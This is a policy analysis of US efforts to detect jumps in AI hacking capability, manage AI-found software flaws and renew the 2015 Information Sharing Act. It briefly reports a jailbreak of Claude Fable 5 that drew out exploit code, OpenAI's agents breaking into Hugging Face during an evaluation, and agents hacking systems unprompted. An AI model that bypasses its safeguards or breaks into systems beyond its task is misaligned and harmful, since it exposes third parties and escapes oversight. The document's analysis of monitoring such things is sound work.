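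A warrant like those the FBI has used would come too late for the invented library, because there would be no malicious code to delete until attackers had broken in. The FBI also could not send one patch to every affected machine, because the library sits inside hundreds of products and each vendor would first have to build its own version with the missing length check added.

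## Watching for sudden jumps in AI capability

How fast system owners need to patch depends on what attackers' models can do, and a single model release can change that. CISA waited nine weeks for full access to Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced it. The House members, in their sixth request, ask ONCD for a process that would detect the next large rise in capability sooner and alert the agencies that have to respond.

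### What the House members want to measure

The process would build on the model tests that CAISI, NIST's AI testing body, already leads. In the letter that Rep. Latta's office published, the process covers three fields: hacking, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI research. The members of Congress include AI research because a model that helps to build its successor could bring the next jump sooner and leave less time to prepare. Such a model would also be more tempting to steal.

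For hacking, agencies would measure what kinds of flaws a model can reliably find or exploit, how many tokens it uses for each useful result, and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and developers charge by the token. Cost matters because a model that succeeds only once in 1,000 tries can still be dangerous if an attacker can afford 1,000 tries.

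Testers would have to agree on what counts as "useful" before they could compare models. OpenAI's October scan of the Linux kernel cost about $520 per candidate flaw, about $700 per flaw the company reproduced, and nearly $1,300 per working exploit. The members also ask for the cost of a patch, which would help show whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new model. If exploits became ten times cheaper and tested patches only twice as cheap, attackers would probably gain more. ONCD would use the results to judge whether releasing a model, or expanding access to it, is likely to reduce or increase risk.

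The members want companies and testers to have a secure way to share sensitive results, including classified ones. They also want timely briefings for Congress when a new capability affects national security or critical infrastructure. They do not mention warning software maintainers, who also need to hear about a big advance so they can recheck old bugs like PHP's.

ONCD would also plan for five emergencies:

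- Someone steals a model's weights, or appears to have done so.
- Unauthorized people get into a restricted model.
- A rival successfully distills a model as capable as Mythos Preview.
- A foreign or freely downloadable model reaches similar hacking ability.
- An American company releases a comparable model with weak safeguards or none.

Nobody can take back stolen weights or a downloaded model, so the plan for those cases would mostly be warnings and faster patching. The members also ask what secure facilities the government or industry would need to run models stronger than Mythos Preview, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before a wider release.

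### What a jump looks like in data

Some of the clearest public measurements are in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The institute's main test is a fixed set of hacking tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does or breaking into a website. Staff estimate how long each task would take a human expert, and they timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. They then calculate a model's "time horizon," the length of task it would complete 80% of the time.

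A horizon that starts at H₀ and doubles every d months will be H₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months. In November 2025, the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by 5.9 in a year.

Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends by a wide margin. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview appeared a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, and it succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks that the institute expects to take a person more than eight hours. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend for its date, so this comparison could overstate the jump.

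The institute also runs simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In one of them, "The Last Ones," a model starts with a foothold inside a small corporate network and has to complete a 32-step attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower," succeeding in three of ten attempts.

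These networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that either model could take over a well-guarded company. But the later version of Mythos Preview achieved more than the version the institute tested first, although Anthropic released no new model in between. An agency that tests each model only once, before its release, could miss such an improvement.

### Jump, noise or a better test

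Small samples make it hard to tell models apart. On "The Last Ones," Mythos Preview finished twice as often as GPT-5.5, but the two models had only nine successes in 20 attempts between them. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide 37% of the time. It is therefore uncertain which of the two is better, though both are clearly ahead of models that never finished.

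The same caution applies to the long tasks. A model that can solve 80% of all possible eight-hour hacking problems would have about a one in four chance of solving all six in a random sample. Perfect scores on those six show that a model is very good at long tasks, but they are consistent with a wide range of horizons.

The test is also nearing the limit of what it can measure. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so a model with a time horizon of 15 hours and one with a horizon of 150 hours would both score close to 100%. The institute cannot say whether the two models are a one-time jump or part of a faster trend, and it is developing harder tests. If another jump happens before those are ready, the current tests will barely show it.

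A change in the test can be mistaken for a change in the models. The institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new results with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. On the ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably keep improving beyond that. An agency that raised its limit between two tests, or gave the newer model better tools, would have to retest the older model under the same conditions before calling the difference a jump.

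The trend is the least certain part of identifying a jump. The estimated doubling time for the horizon was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. After a year, a model exactly on the faster trend would have about twice the horizon that the slower trend predicts, so it would have looked like a jump under the November estimate but like ordinary progress under the February one. The February estimate is fairly stable, since leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the institute fitted it to a small number of models.

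Mythos Preview looks less exceptional by other measurements. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. According to the AI Security Institute, METR's data imply that this length doubles every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months with it. Meserole argued at the June hearing that forecasters had expected such abilities. That argument fits METR's broader measure better than it fits the institute's hacking tasks. A model can be on trend in general software work and far ahead of the trend in hacking, so an agency has to choose its measure before it can define a jump.

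### A trigger rule

The House members leave it to ONCD to define a jump. A simple rule would be to raise an alarm when a new model's horizon is at least twice what the trend predicts. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model with twice the expected horizon has arrived 4.7 months early. A model with four times the expected horizon has arrived more than nine months early, which gives defenders that much less time to prepare.

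A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows what the rule would cost. Suppose an office tests 24 models a year, of which 23 are on trend and one has jumped, so that its true horizon is four times the expected one. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and each alarm leads to a $300,000 recheck.

| Alarm when the horizon exceeds the trend by | False alarms a year | Yearly cost of rechecking them | Chance of catching the real jump |
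|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 3.7 | $1.1 million | 99.9% |
| 2 times | 0.5 | $160,000 | 98% |
| 2.8 times | 0.03 | $9,000 | 84% |

The threshold in the middle row looks best. The lowest threshold would catch almost no additional jumps, and four in five of its alarms would be false. The highest would save about $150,000 a year but miss one real jump in six.

False alarms do little harm because the first response is only another test. If the office instead took a model offline after every alarm, it would do so needlessly about once every two years in the middle row's case. The recheck should use tasks that no developer has seen, with the same token limit. If its errors were independent of the first test's, both tests would raise a false alarm about once in 80 years, and the office would still catch the real jump 95% of the time. In practice the two tests would share some errors, such as those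 in the estimates of human working time, so false alarms on both would be more frequent.

The rule also stops working when models complete nearly every task. The office would therefore need a second trigger. When any model solves all the longest tasks, the office would build harder ones and treat the model as a possible jump in capability until the new tasks are ready.

### Section 3 of the executive order

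Three weeks after the letter, Executive Order 14409 set up a narrower process. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.

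The members wanted to build on CAISI's work and cover three fields. The order covers only hacking, and the lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, about the process. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," but the order does not mention briefings for Congress. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

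The NSA is worth involving because its staff know what a real attack requires and can compare a model's exploits with secret ones. They are also used to keeping test material confidential, which prevents developers from training on it. But the agency could use a strong model for its own operations, so it has an interest in how widely others may use the same model. The order requires the director to consult other officials but does not give them a veto.

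The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq.

Thirty days may be enough to run a set of tests, but it gives software makers little time to fix anything. The government gets the model before other trusted partners, so most software makers cannot yet use it to search their own code. Even if the NSA immediately passed on everything it found, the two volunteers in the earlier example would fix only five flaws in a month.

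### What the administration has built since August

The administration says it finished the framework on time. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A day later, Axios reported that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

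Most of what outsiders know about Trump's AI framework comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, meaning users cannot download it, and must combine "state-of-the-art" capabilities with national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, with no single office in charge.

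The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. It therefore doesn't cover one of the emergencies in the House letter, a freely downloadable model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview. The government can still test an open model once it is public, but by then attackers have it too. The exclusion may have been a concession to developers who feared that reviews would turn into restrictions. Offering to test open models before release, without any power to block them, would have addressed that concern and still provided a warning.

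Officials encouraged companies to share models that are close to release. Later versions of a model can be much stronger than earlier ones, so testing a near-final version gives a better idea of what the public will get. But the government then learns about a jump in capability later than it would by testing during development.

Semafor reported in August that companies not briefed by officials may stay away because they know too little about the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." It probably introduced few new tests at first, since Semafor reported that people expected it to resemble evaluations already under way. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition from the left and right that wanted the framework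 published. Stan noted that only large companies had read the rules and that most open-source developers had not been invited to the preview.

The framework also lacks a process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). This gap became obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government.

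As of December 2026, the administration does not appear to have named any model that the NSA director has designated as covered, or to have said how many developers have used the 30-day access. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework has detected anything.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the name follows an executive order requiring agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Cantwell and Rounds addressed their November letter to the "Super Intelligence Task Force,"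 meaning Clayton's group. The Justice Department has a separate unit with that name, which deals with foreign agents, organized crime and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that Clayton's group adopted its charter on 15 October. The group has 120 days from then, until around 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability." These subjects are closer to the House members' three fields than section 3 of the order is, although none is explicitly AI research.

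According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and a vice chair of the group, is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but they stated no penalty, and the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

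Such a system would help with some of the emergencies in the House letter, like stolen weights or unauthorized users. It would be less useful for noticing a jump in capability, because a model can become much better at hacking without anything going wrong, and someone has to run a test to find out.

The companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September are also adding their own controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six of them agreed on 3 December to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its tests and acted on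 the results, but comparing models from different companies would still require a common test.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, ten days after the order and before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. This was the administration's firmest response to a model's hacking ability. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to DW.

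Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the shutdown to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June,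 and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

If Anthropic's account is right, the researchers had found a weakness in the safeguards that gave access to nothing new. The government could have checked this before acting by comparing what the bypass allowed with what models already on the market could do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and it chose the tests. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, but CAISI has not published its results. The government never published or explained its order, so it may have had classified reasons for concern.

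The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has regularly done this for computer chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Just Security warned that one-off private orders leave industry and the public unable to tell what the threat is. Other developers could not learn from the order which weaknesses to fix in their own models.

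The order also left defenders who used Mythos 5 to look for flaws without access for at least two weeks, while anyone who had already copied the bypass could presumably try it on weaker models. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to block the bypass within a few days and let partners in the United States keep using Mythos 5.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would score low on at least the first two criteria. The scale would be a reasonable start for deciding when the government should intervene, if someone other than the developers scores the jailbreaks. Anthropic drafted the scale and is refining it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which have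 products that could be suspended.

### Which agency should do the measuring

The House members and the executive order divide the work differently, and the Super Intelligence Force has since become another possible leader. The table compares the main candidates on what a monitoring agency would need, though its assessments of expertise and independence are judgments.

| Candidate | Authority | Expertise | Access to models | Access to secrets | Independence |
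|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cannot compel a test | Tests models and their safeguards | Agreements with some developers | Limited without other agencies' help | Civilian, but under growing White House influence |
| NSA | Its director decides which models are covered | Very strong in hacking | Early, under the framework | Extensive | Has its own uses for flaws and strong models |
| CISA | Can direct civilian agencies, but not developers | Software flaws and infrastructure | Came late for Mythos Preview | Some | No spying mission, but part of a cabinet department |
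| Energy Department laboratories | None over developers | Nuclear science, some biology, large computers | By agreement | Extensive on nuclear weapons | Some, since contractors run most of them |
| Treasury | Shares the lead on section 3 | Banks and financial risk | Under the framework | Some | Its secretary sits on the Super Intelligence Force |
| Other intelligence agencies | None over American developers | Foreign models, theft and espionage | Mostly through other agencies | Extensive | Want strong models for their own work |
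| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies, but cannot compel companies | Borrows it from its members | Depends on what companies report | Its chair oversees the intelligence agencies | None from the White House |

No candidate does well in every column. CAISI is the best suited to run the tests, because it exists to test models and does not exploit flaws. But the House members' decision to build on it looked stronger in May than it does now. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally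 to a White House office. Some hope this will bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings.

The NSA should contribute to the hacking tests but shouldn't be the only agency interpreting the results. It can check whether a model's exploits would work against real defenses, and it may know whether a foreign government has something similar. The Energy Department's laboratories are better placed to judge whether a model could help with nuclear weapons, and they have the computers to run large models in secure rooms. They have already begun to work with the other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, a June presidential memorandum told the Energy Department, the NSA and others to cooperate with industry on AI security, possibly including joint testing. NIST also signed an AI agreement with the department's science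 office in August.

CISA should hear the results early because it has to tell hospitals and water utilities what to do about them. The Treasury can advise banks, but its work does little to prepare it to judge how well a model writes exploits. ONCD or the Super Intelligence Force could bring these agencies together and brief Congress. ONCD has a smaller conflict of interest because, unlike the Force's chair, it does not oversee the intelligence agencies.

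This division would work only if CAISI could record and report its result before other officials decided how to respond. Otherwise, an administration that wanted a product launched or a company punished could influence the measurement as well as the decision.

### Classified and public results

If an agency published its hacking tasks, developers could train on them, perhaps by accident, and later scores would mean little. A NIST testbed program launched in July partly solves this problem by using data withheld from developers. Some results also need to be kept secret, because a report that a certain model is excellent at breaking into one brand of firewall would help criminals choose both a tool and a target.

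Benchmark scores are much less sensitive than the tasks themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes success rates, token limits and margins of error without releasing exploits, so outsiders could see that its longest tasks had become too easy. If a benchmark were classified, it could stay too easy for a year without anyone outside the government noticing. Publication also gives small organizations a warning they would not otherwise get. For example, two volunteers without security clearances could read that new models now solve eight-hour tasks and decide to recheck their old bugs.

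The United States has become more secretive about its testing. The benchmark is classified, and CAISI no longer publishes its tests. At the December meeting, the Super Intelligence Force and the companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," according to CNA. That may well be correct, but a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption needs to know which systems the government examined and how confident it is. The government could publish a score, the test conditions and a comparison with earlier models for each major model, while keeping the tasks and exploits secret.

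### Voluntary and required tests

Developers who cooperate voluntarily can give testers more than a law could easily require. Anthropic, for example, has promised to provide staff to work alongside government evaluators, computing power for tests, and early access to its models and safeguards. Testers in a voluntary scheme can also change their methods quickly when a test becomes too easy.

Monitoring for sudden jumps has to include developers that do not volunteer. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the order could leave gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Suppose ten developers are equally likely to produce the next jump, and eight take part. Even with perfect tests, the office would have a one in five chance of missing the jump before release. The real chance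 could be higher, because a company with something to hide has more reason to stay out.

The government's other powers complicate the decision to volunteer a model for testing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for export controls, so a developer who volunteers a model may help build the case for restricting it. After the Fable 5 suspension, a cautious lawyer could advise a client not to ask whether its model is covered. Refusing may not be safe either, since the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. Companies could end up cooperating without knowing the rules, mainly because they fear what officials might do.

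A duty to submit the most capable models for testing would be fairer if it applied equally to every large developer and a high score did not automatically block a release. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones, which is a reason to limit the duty to models near the frontier.

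### Hacking alone or several fields

The hacking tests matter most for planning how to handle software flaws. They are also comparatively cheap and objective, because a program either crashes or doesn't. Biology is slower to test. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the British institute found non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, and that it used a real laboratory to test this. Such a test can take weeks, and few agencies can run one safely.

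A process that covers only hacking would miss some early signs that models are getting better at it. Anthropic did not build Mythos Preview solely to find flaws, and the House members attribute its skill at finding them to wider progress in coding, reasoning and tool use. A model that became much better at AI research could also shorten the doubling time that the trigger rule depends on. If the doubling time fell from 4.7 months to two, the horizon would grow 64-fold in a year instead of about sixfold, and a test that seemed hard could become useless within about six months.

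The fields can have different tests and different testers. The British institute has shown that one organization can cover several fields by studying more than 30 advanced systems in areas that include hacking, chemistry and biology. But it has about eight times CAISI's budget, and spreading CAISI's $10 million a year over three fields could produce three weak sets of tests. Until Congress or the administration provides more money, CAISI could run the hacking tests on every major model, add a short test of AI research skill, and ask the Energy Department's laboratories to examine the few models that score far above the trend.

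## What would need a change in the law

The House members' seventh request was about laws that hinder coordination. In the text that Rep. Latta's office published, they suggest changing the 2015 Information Sharing Act, supporting open-source maintainers, and having the government accredit defenders, who could then use restricted models.

Much of the rest of the letter needs no new law. ONCD can call companies to a meeting, CISA can already receive and coordinate reports, and agencies can test a model if its developer agrees. Congress would probably have to act before the government could pay maintainers on a large scale, give accredited defenders legal protection, or patch private machines without a warrant. In early December 2026, the most urgent legal issue was that the 2015 act, which officials say Gold Eagle depends on, was due to expire on 11 December.

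### How the 2015 Information Sharing Act works

The act lets companies and individuals share two kinds of information for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would forbid it. A "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify things like hostile scanning of a network, a way around a security control, the harm from an attack, or a security vulnerability. A "defensive measure" is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability, such as a firewall rule or a patch. Measures that break into or damage other people's machines don't qualify.

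Before sharing, a company has to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. If it follows the rules, it gets several protections:

- Courts must dismiss lawsuits against the company for sharing or receiving the information.
- Competitors can exchange the information without violating antitrust law, although they still may not use the exchange to fix prices or divide up customers.
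- Agencies must withhold the information from people who file public-records requests.
- Federal and state governments may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. They may still draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules.

Sharing also doesn't waive a company's trade-secret protection or legal privilege. The act creates no duty to share anything or to warn others about what a company receives.

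### A flaw that nobody has exploited

The act appears to cover an AI-found flaw even if nobody has used it in an attack. Its list of threat indicators includes a vulnerability, defined as any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that "could" help someone defeat a security control. Guidance from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice gives the example of a software publisher that reports a vulnerability in its own product. The act does not distinguish between flaws found by people and flaws found by models, so the missing length check in the invented file library would qualify either way.

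Whether the act covers the rest of a vulnerability report is less certain, because it protects only what is "necessary" to describe or identify the flaw. A proof of concept probably qualifies, since the act also lists methods of exploiting a vulnerability. It would be harder to argue that a list of 300 hospitals running the faulty program is necessary. A measurement of how often a model finds such flaws may not qualify either, because it describes the model more than any vulnerability. The act does not cover findings about biological or chemical weapons, so legally protecting companies that share them, as the members suggest, would need new legislation. Competitors can often exchange safety findings without breaking antitrust law, but without a clear exemption their lawyers may advise against it.

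A company's protection against lawsuits also depends on how it shares information. Private companies that share with each other are protected if they follow the act. A company that sends information to the government electronically is generally protected only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's process, which CISA runs. Exceptions cover follow-up discussions and companies that write to their own regulators. The Treasury leads Gold Eagle, but a report sent through CISA's system is more likely to be protected than an email to a Treasury official. After notifying Congress, the president could designate another civilian agency to receive reports, though the act rules out the Defense Department and the NSA. No designation of the Treasury appears to have been made public.

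The act protects people who share information about a flaw but doesn't give them permission to look for flaws in other people's systems. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. An exemption for security research under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has to be renewed every three years.

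*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley suggested making AI developers criminally liable when their agents hack other systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act currently requires intent, and in many recent cases nobody had told the agent to break in. If Congress made this change without an exception for careful research, it could deter people who use agents to find and report flaws.

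### A bank reports its own flaw

Two days after Gold Eagle opened, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting vulnerabilities. For example, a national bank might run a restricted model over its document system and find the missing length check in its copy of the file library. Its lawyers would want to know whether a report to Gold Eagle could reach the bank's examiners, because its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is part of the Treasury.

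If the report qualifies under the act and goes through the right channel, a customer could not sue the bank for telling the government, a journalist could not get the report through a public-records request, and the regulator could not use it as the basis for an enforcement action against the bank's lawful activities.

The word "lawful" is open to interpretation. If the bank had known about the flaw for a year and done nothing, its regulator might claim that the delay itself broke the rules on safe banking. The regulator can also act on anything its examiners find themselves, and examiners who have heard about a report would know where to look.

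The act does not protect the bank from claims about the flaw itself. If criminals had already used the flaw to steal account records, customers could sue over the theft and demand the bank's internal documents. The bank would also have to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious enough incident had occurred. A report to Gold Eagle would not replace that notice, since *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to keep using existing channels to report incidents. The act also leaves contracts in force, so the bank would have to check whether it had agreed to keep defects in a supplier's software confidential.

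Whether the bank should accept these risks depends partly on who else has the flaw. If the flaw is only in code the bank wrote for itself, the bank can fix it, and few outsiders need a report. If the flaw is in the library, a report could protect hundreds of other organizations, but the bank would bear the legal risk alone. Its lawyers might prefer that the bank tell the library's two volunteers directly, because the act protects private sharing even when it doesn't go through the government. This would get the flaw fixed, but Gold Eagle would not learn about it and could not match it with other reports.

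The government could reduce these risks without waiting for Congress. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that contract terms or administration policies could add to the act's protections. But when Gold Eagle opened, the administration had published no guidance on which confidentiality protections applied, according to an article in National Law Review. The article described the role of Carnegie Mellon's institute as somewhat reassuring, because the institute is a federally funded research center that has to avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. Its role is less reassuring now that reports to CISA go to a system the agency runs itself. The Treasury could also promise in writing that Gold Eagle will not pass a bank's reports to the bank's examiners.

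### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress wrote the act to last ten years, until 30 September 2025. It then lapsed for about six weeks during that autumn's government shutdown. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse, which appears to have lasted a few days early in 2026. Congress then extended the act to 30 September 2026. On 2 September, President Trump signed a temporary spending law that moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

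Few people seem to oppose the cyber information-sharing law itself. But Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His committee handles the law, so supporters have relied on attaching short extensions to bills Congress has to pass for other reasons.

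The House has approved a longer renewal in section 1706 of its defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. MeriTalk reports that the section would extend the act through 2035, define AI and critical infrastructure, and update the government's information-sharing procedures. It would also address the use of AI for cybersecurity and require the government to remain able to share threat indicators in real time and give voluntary technical help. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the two chambers' negotiators to keep the section. Banks and utilities were among the industries behind the request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

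A ten-year renewal would remove the repeated deadlines, but it might not settle whether every part of a report to Gold Eagle is protected. Congress could settle that in a sentence or two by naming Gold Eagle as an approved channel and stating that the act covers a full vulnerability report, including its proof of concept. MeriTalk does not mention any such change.

The Senate never began debating its own defense bill. On 14 July, a motion to start debate failed with 50 votes for and 46 against, ten short of the 60 it needed. By early December, negotiators were in the final stages of writing a compromise between the chambers, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026). The main obstacle was a dispute over funding the war with Iran, unrelated to software flaws.

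On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a vote on a package that could combine temporary government funding with the defense bill. He said the text might come out that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). Senator John Kennedy told Jewish Insider that negotiators were "90% there" on the funding measure but still waiting for the White House. As of 4 December, no extension of the act, long or short, had become law, and it was unclear whether the final package would include section 1706.

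The act could also get another short extension in a temporary funding bill. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that the White House has suggested temporary funding through 31 March, and that the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee prefers an end date in February. The bill would have to extend the act explicitly, because funding the government would not automatically renew it.

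If the act lapses, information companies shared earlier stays protected, but new reports don't get the act's protections. Companies could fall back on a 2002 law that protects information they voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about the security of critical infrastructure. That law has no expiry date, and it limits public access to the information and its use in lawsuits. But companies have to ask for the protection, and the law offers no comparable antitrust exemption for exchanges with competitors. A short lapse might do little immediate harm, though a company deciding whether to connect its scanning system to Gold Eagle for several years would have good reason to wait.

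### The bills in Congress

Most of the bills whose titles suggest they would handle software flaws found by AI are about the security of AI systems. A way to trick a chatbot into revealing private data is a flaw in an AI system, while the missing length check is an ordinary software flaw, even if a model found it. The table shows which kind of flaw each bill covers and where the bill stood in early December.

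| Bill | Which flaws it covers | What it would do for disclosure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | Flaws in AI systems | Apparently create one place to report them | In the House Science Committee since 18 June |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Both | Review vulnerability databases, reporting standards and the VEP | Introduced by Senator Mark Warner, with no known committee vote |
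| Great American AI Act | Mainly risks from AI models | Nothing known for ordinary flaws | Still a discussion draft in July |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Mainly AI used for defense | Indirect help through voluntary standards | Introduced 22 October, sent to House Science |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Major cyber incidents, including AI attacks | Recommend improvements after an attack | Introduced in November |
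| AI INSIGHT Act | AI agents on federal networks | Little | Introduced in November |
| SECURE IT Act | Security of the IT industry generally | Put part of CISA's role into law | Introduced in November |
| BRIDGE AI Act | No particular kind | Bring AI specialists to CISA | Introduced in November |

None of these bills appears to write Gold Eagle into law. Congress also has little time to pass them, because any still pending when the next Congress begins in January will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

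H.R. 9333 has the most misleading title here, because the bill seems to cover flaws in AI systems rather than flaws found by AI. FastDemocracy's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. Its sponsors appear to be Reps. Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer. In a press release from Ross's office, Beyer described a central way to report possible "security and safety vulnerabilities in AI systems." Someone who found a dangerous flaw in a chatbot could report it there, but the bill probably wouldn't help the two volunteers sort 30 reports about their library.

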